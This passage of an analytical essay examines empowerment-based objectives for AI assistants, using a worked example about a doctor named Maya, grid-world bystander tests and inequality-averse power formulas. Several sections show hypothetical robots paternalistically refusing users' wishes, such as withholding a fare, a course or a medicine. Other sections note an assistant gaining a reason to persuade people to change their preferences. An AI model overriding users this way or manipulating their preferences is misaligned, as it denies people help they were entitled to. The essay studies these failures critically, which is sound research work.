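| Power, counting the first three goals | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Power, counting all four | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

With the longer list, the measure does reflect the loss of Maya's part in the cure, but only because she can no longer leave the patients ill. By this measure, the clinic has reduced her power, even though it has given her something she badly wanted.

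A designer could record in each state who cured the patients, so that "Maya cures the patients" becomes a separate goal. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch a version that would include this information because it treats every possible course of events as a possible goal. But each outcome then becomes as many goals as there are ways to reach it, so the parts of life that the model describes in the most detail get the most weight.

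### Health counts for what it makes possible

Neutrality does more damage to well-being freedom. Consider malaria, and ignore for a moment its effects on everything else a person does. The two possible goals are having malaria and not having it. With ζ, the weight on reliability, set to 2, the formula gives these results:

| Situation | Power over this part of life |
|---|---|
| Certain to catch malaria | 0 bits |
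| Certain never to catch it | 0 bits |
| Catches it half the time, whatever the person does | −1 bit |
| Can decide, thanks to a perfectly effective net | 1 bit |

To an option-maximizing assistant, eradicating malaria is worth no more in itself than infecting everyone, and infecting everyone is better than leaving infection to chance. A mosquito net is worth more than eradication because its owner could still choose to catch the disease. That choice is worth 1 bit, the same as a choice between two ringtones.

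Illness does reduce power when it stops people from doing other things. If Maya could attain any of eight other goals when well but only two when ill, she would have 3 bits of power if she were certain to stay healthy and 1 bit if she were certain to be infected. Serious diseases usually disable people, so an assistant with this objective would often work hard to prevent them. But it would put little effort into relieving chronic pain that someone had learned to work through, because that person could still attain nearly every goal.

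The example of the woman eating lunch by the river raises a similar problem. When she can see the drowning man and swim out to him, she can attain one more goal, so her power goes up. Her lost peace of mind would count only if the states included her feelings, and even then only as one goal among many.

Experiments with real people have not filled this gap. Neither Du and colleagues nor Ellis and colleagues measured their participants' well-being. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for whatever the person is trying to achieve, and fifteen minutes of programming would have revealed little about well-being.

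### The means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give people the means to harm themselves. The means add an option now, but harm would leave the person with fewer options later. They expect a robot that gives weight to people's later power to provide the means only when it believes the person will most probably not come to harm. In their 2025 paper, they add that the person must be sufficiently rational. No formal analysis supports this hypothesis, but a small calculation shows how it could work.

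As in the choice between a ramp and being carried, consider a single later moment, and suppose the robot prefers whichever plan has the lower average value of 1/n, where n is the number of goals the person can attain. Someone with 10 attainable goals would have 11 with a motorcycle, but a crash would leave them with 4. If p is the chance of a crash, the robot provides the motorcycle when

(1 − p)/11 + p/4 < 1/10,

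which means when p is below about 5.7%. If a crash would leave the person with 9 goals, the limit rises to 45%. If the injury would be agonizing but close off nothing, there is no limit at all.

The same reasoning counts against self-sacrifice. Suppose the fare would raise the number of goals Maya can attain from 10 to 11, but going abroad would make her ill and leave her with 4. The robot doesn't know that she wants to go. In the 2025 version, it plans as if every possible goal were equally likely, so it puts the chance of her going at 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. That is above the limit, so it withholds the fare. A robot that considered only her present power would pay it. The objective is therefore neutral between Maya's goals at any moment, but over time it favours goals she can pursue without giving up others.

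Maya could reasonably call this paternalism. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use the capability approach to model when AI systems benefit people, and they ask when overriding someone for their own good is justified. In their example, a traveller deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and a friend pulls the traveller off. This is justified because the friend knows where the traveller wants to go, the traveller has missed a fact that would change their mind, there is no time to explain, and the pull does little harm. The robot that withholds Maya's fare doesn't meet these conditions, because she knows exactly what she is choosing. A goal-agnostic robot could never meet the first condition, because it doesn't know what the person would choose.

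### When helping one person costs another

Maya's journey matters most to her patients, and a robot that serves only her has no reason to consider them. The grid-world tests in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* showed how a bystander can lose influence as a result. The rates for each kind of assistant, with 100 worlds apiece, were:

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
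|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The researchers suggest that an empowerment-maximizing assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. An assistant that had to stand beside a box to move it sometimes arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and waited inside.

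These figures show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. Any fall counted, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might score around 50% by chance. The 96% is strong evidence of harm, but the figures between 43% and 61% are much weaker evidence. The 27% and 31% suggest that bystanders usually kept their influence or gained some.

The paper also proves when the bystander must lose influence. An action is a trade-off if it gives the user more influence than a random assistant would, and the bystander less. The bystander loses overall if the assistant takes so many extra trade-offs that the total influence lost through them exceeds any the bystander gains in other ways. This result is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it shifts the focus from how crowded the world is to what the assistant chooses to do.

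When the researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, the bystander also reached more goals. They weighted the two people equally, but say there is no established answer to whose interests should come first.

### Protecting whoever has least power

Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power gives most weight to whoever has least. Its general version is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with the sum taken over everyone,

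where I is a person's power in bits and ξ (xi) controls how strongly the robot avoids inequality. If ξ is 1 and a person is certain to attain any of n goals, 2^(−I) is simply 1/n. The robot then tries to make the sum of everyone's 1/n as small as possible, so an extra goal matters less the more a person already has.

Suppose a user and a bystander can each attain four goals. By blocking a corridor, the assistant could increase the user's attainable goals to eight but reduce the bystander's to two. An assistant that considered only the user would block it. One that added up their bits would be indifferent, since 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1. Heitzig and Potham's robot is designed to minimize the sum of the reciprocals, which blocking would raise from 0.5 (1/4 + 1/4) to 0.625 (1/8 + 1/2), so it would leave the corridor open.

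Their 2025 paper states the rule as an exchange rate. If one person loses one of many options, the robot must give at least two options to someone who has equally many, or at least five to someone who has twice as many.

The rule most strongly protects a person's last remaining choice. Cutting someone from two goals to one adds 1/2 to the sum, and one other person who starts with two goals can't offset that, however many they gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, which is only one person if ξ is 1. If two others could each go from two goals to five, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, and the robot would take away the first person's last choice. Protecting that choice against gains by a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10.

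Even with ξ at 1, people who have many options count for very little. No gain to someone with a hundred goals could outweigh giving a third goal to someone with two. Heitzig and Potham accept that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Another of their axioms requires the robot to treat everyone alike, so it can't favour its owner, which may reduce demand for it. Differences in power are also a poor guide to differences in well-being. A rich man in constant pain may have more options than almost anyone else, so he would be among the last to get help.

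When the robot counts everyone, it reverses its decision and pays Maya's fare. If she goes, her goals fall from 10 to 4, which adds 0.15 to the sum, but a single patient who goes from one goal to two subtracts 0.5. The robot is paying for the patients' sake, though, and it would have the same reason to steer a doctor who wanted to stay at home into going abroad.

The formula also assumes a fixed set of people. Each person adds to the sum, and a lower sum is better, so each death would improve the score of a robot that dropped people when they died. To prevent this, the robot would have to keep the dead in the sum as people with no options. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems in population ethics and leave them open. Their grid-world test involved only one person, so it couldn't show how the robot would divide power among people in practice.

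### Weighting goals by what a person seems to want

Inequality aversion changes whose goals matter most, but it still treats all of one person's goals alike. For the fare to count for more than the paint, someone or something has to judge that it matters more, and goal-agnostic design was meant to avoid that judgment.

One possibility is to let the assistant learn it from Maya. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by the estimated probability that the person has it:

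I = log₂ Σ w · C^ζ,

where C is the attainment score and w is the weight. Suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.8 to working abroad, 0.1 to the surgery as it is and 0.05 to each new colour. The weighted sum is 0.9 with the fare and 0.2 with the paint, so the assistant pays the fare. With equal weights of 0.25, the sums would be 0.5 and 0.75. Designers could adjust how quickly the weights change, and so choose any position between a goal-agnostic assistant and one that simply pursues its best guess.

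*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar compromise. The system acts on its estimate of what the person wants when it has good reason to be confident, and shifts toward preserving the person's options when their preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable.

The assistant can then make mistakes that option maximization avoids, such as putting a block on the square a person wants to reach. It also has a reason again to change what people want. If it can't provide the fare, it can raise Maya's score by persuading her to prefer staying at home. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that the system should model how its actions affect people's beliefs and preferences, but somebody must still decide which effects are acceptable.

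The source of the estimate matters too. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies so that developers can train an assistant to produce better ones. Although the model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. The researchers think this may be a weakness of training on short-term preferences, or may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A designer who chooses between these explanations is deciding which of people's wishes deserve weight.

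Even an accurate estimate of a person's goals would help the assistant serve her agency more than her well-being. A mother who has learned to consider her own hunger unimportant, for example, would get little help finding food for herself. And if the assistant became certain that a person had a single goal, it would value a set of options only by the best option for that goal, as V(S) does, and would count removing all the others as no loss.

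### Setting minimums for central capabilities

Sen would let the public decide which capabilities deserve the most weight. London and Heidari offer a formal model that goes part of the way, although it sets minimums instead of weights and takes its list from Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which include life, bodily health and play. Let Q be a person's capability set, and let Q* contain only the lives in Q that reach the minimum for every capability on the list. An AI system may affect the person only if it meets two conditions:

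- It doesn't leave Q* empty.
- For each of the best lives in Q, judged by the person's own considered values, it leaves open a life at least as good.

These conditions define what is permissible. To count as meaningful help, a system must improve Q* or the best lives open to the person. A system that only enlarges Q provides a weak benefit. London and Heidari's example is a voice-controlled speaker that saves its owner from reaching for a phone.

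The model works well for the earlier cases. New paint is a weak benefit to Maya, and the fare is a meaningful one. Her life abroad may fall below the minimum for health, but under the model people may choose such a life if they could have done otherwise. Making a person certain to catch malaria would put every life open to them below that minimum and violate the first condition, even if the illness didn't prevent them from doing anything else.

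The second condition brings back the problem of finding out what people want and makes it harder, because London and Heidari distinguish considered values from passing preferences. Like V(S), it also lets a system remove from a person's options any life that the person thinks is worse in every respect than one that remains.

To meet the first condition, somebody has to draw up the list and set the minimums. If a philosopher does it, communities are left to implement someone else's ideal, which is Crocker's complaint about Nussbaum. If the public does it, a majority may overlook a capability that only a minority needs. London and Heidari hope their model can support methods for asking affected people what would help them, but they leave that work, and the question of whose claims come first, to future research. They also don't intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, so for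 now their model can guide designers but can't serve as a robot's objective.

### Using power only as a limit

Heitzig and Potham also mention a more modest use for their measure: a robot could help its user in the ordinary way, provided human power doesn't fall in the long run. With one person and the remaining parameters set to 1, the robot adds up 1/n over all future steps, discounting each step by γᵣ. It may act only if it expects the total to be no higher than if n stayed at its present level forever.

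For a person with 10 attainable goals and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. Suppose the person asks for help joining a demanding course that would leave them with 8 attainable goals for 20 steps and 12 from then on. The total is about 9.1, which is below the limit, so the robot helps. If the course would only return them to 10 goals after the 20 steps, the total is about 10.5, which is above the limit, and the robot refuses even if the person wants to study for its own sake.

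When the measure is used only as a limit, it no longer has to rank every benefit, so it doesn't matter that it gives no special value to preventing malaria if the robot's main objective does. But it can still block a benefit that reduces a person's options. Suppose a medicine would end someone's chronic pain but prevent them from driving or drinking alcohol. They would lose two goals and gain one, which takes them from 10 to 9 and the total to about 11.1, so the robot couldn't help them get it. Minimums for central capabilities would be a better limit in this case, because the person could take the medicine and stay above all of them.

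A limit also needs a main objective to restrict, and Heitzig and Potham suggest inferring what the user wants. The limit takes the present level of power as its standard, so it does not require the robot to give a third option to someone who has two. Sometimes no action can meet that standard. If a person is ageing or an epidemic is spreading, power may fall whatever the robot does. The designer would then have to specify which losses to excuse, and could hardly do so without deciding how much the lost options were worth.
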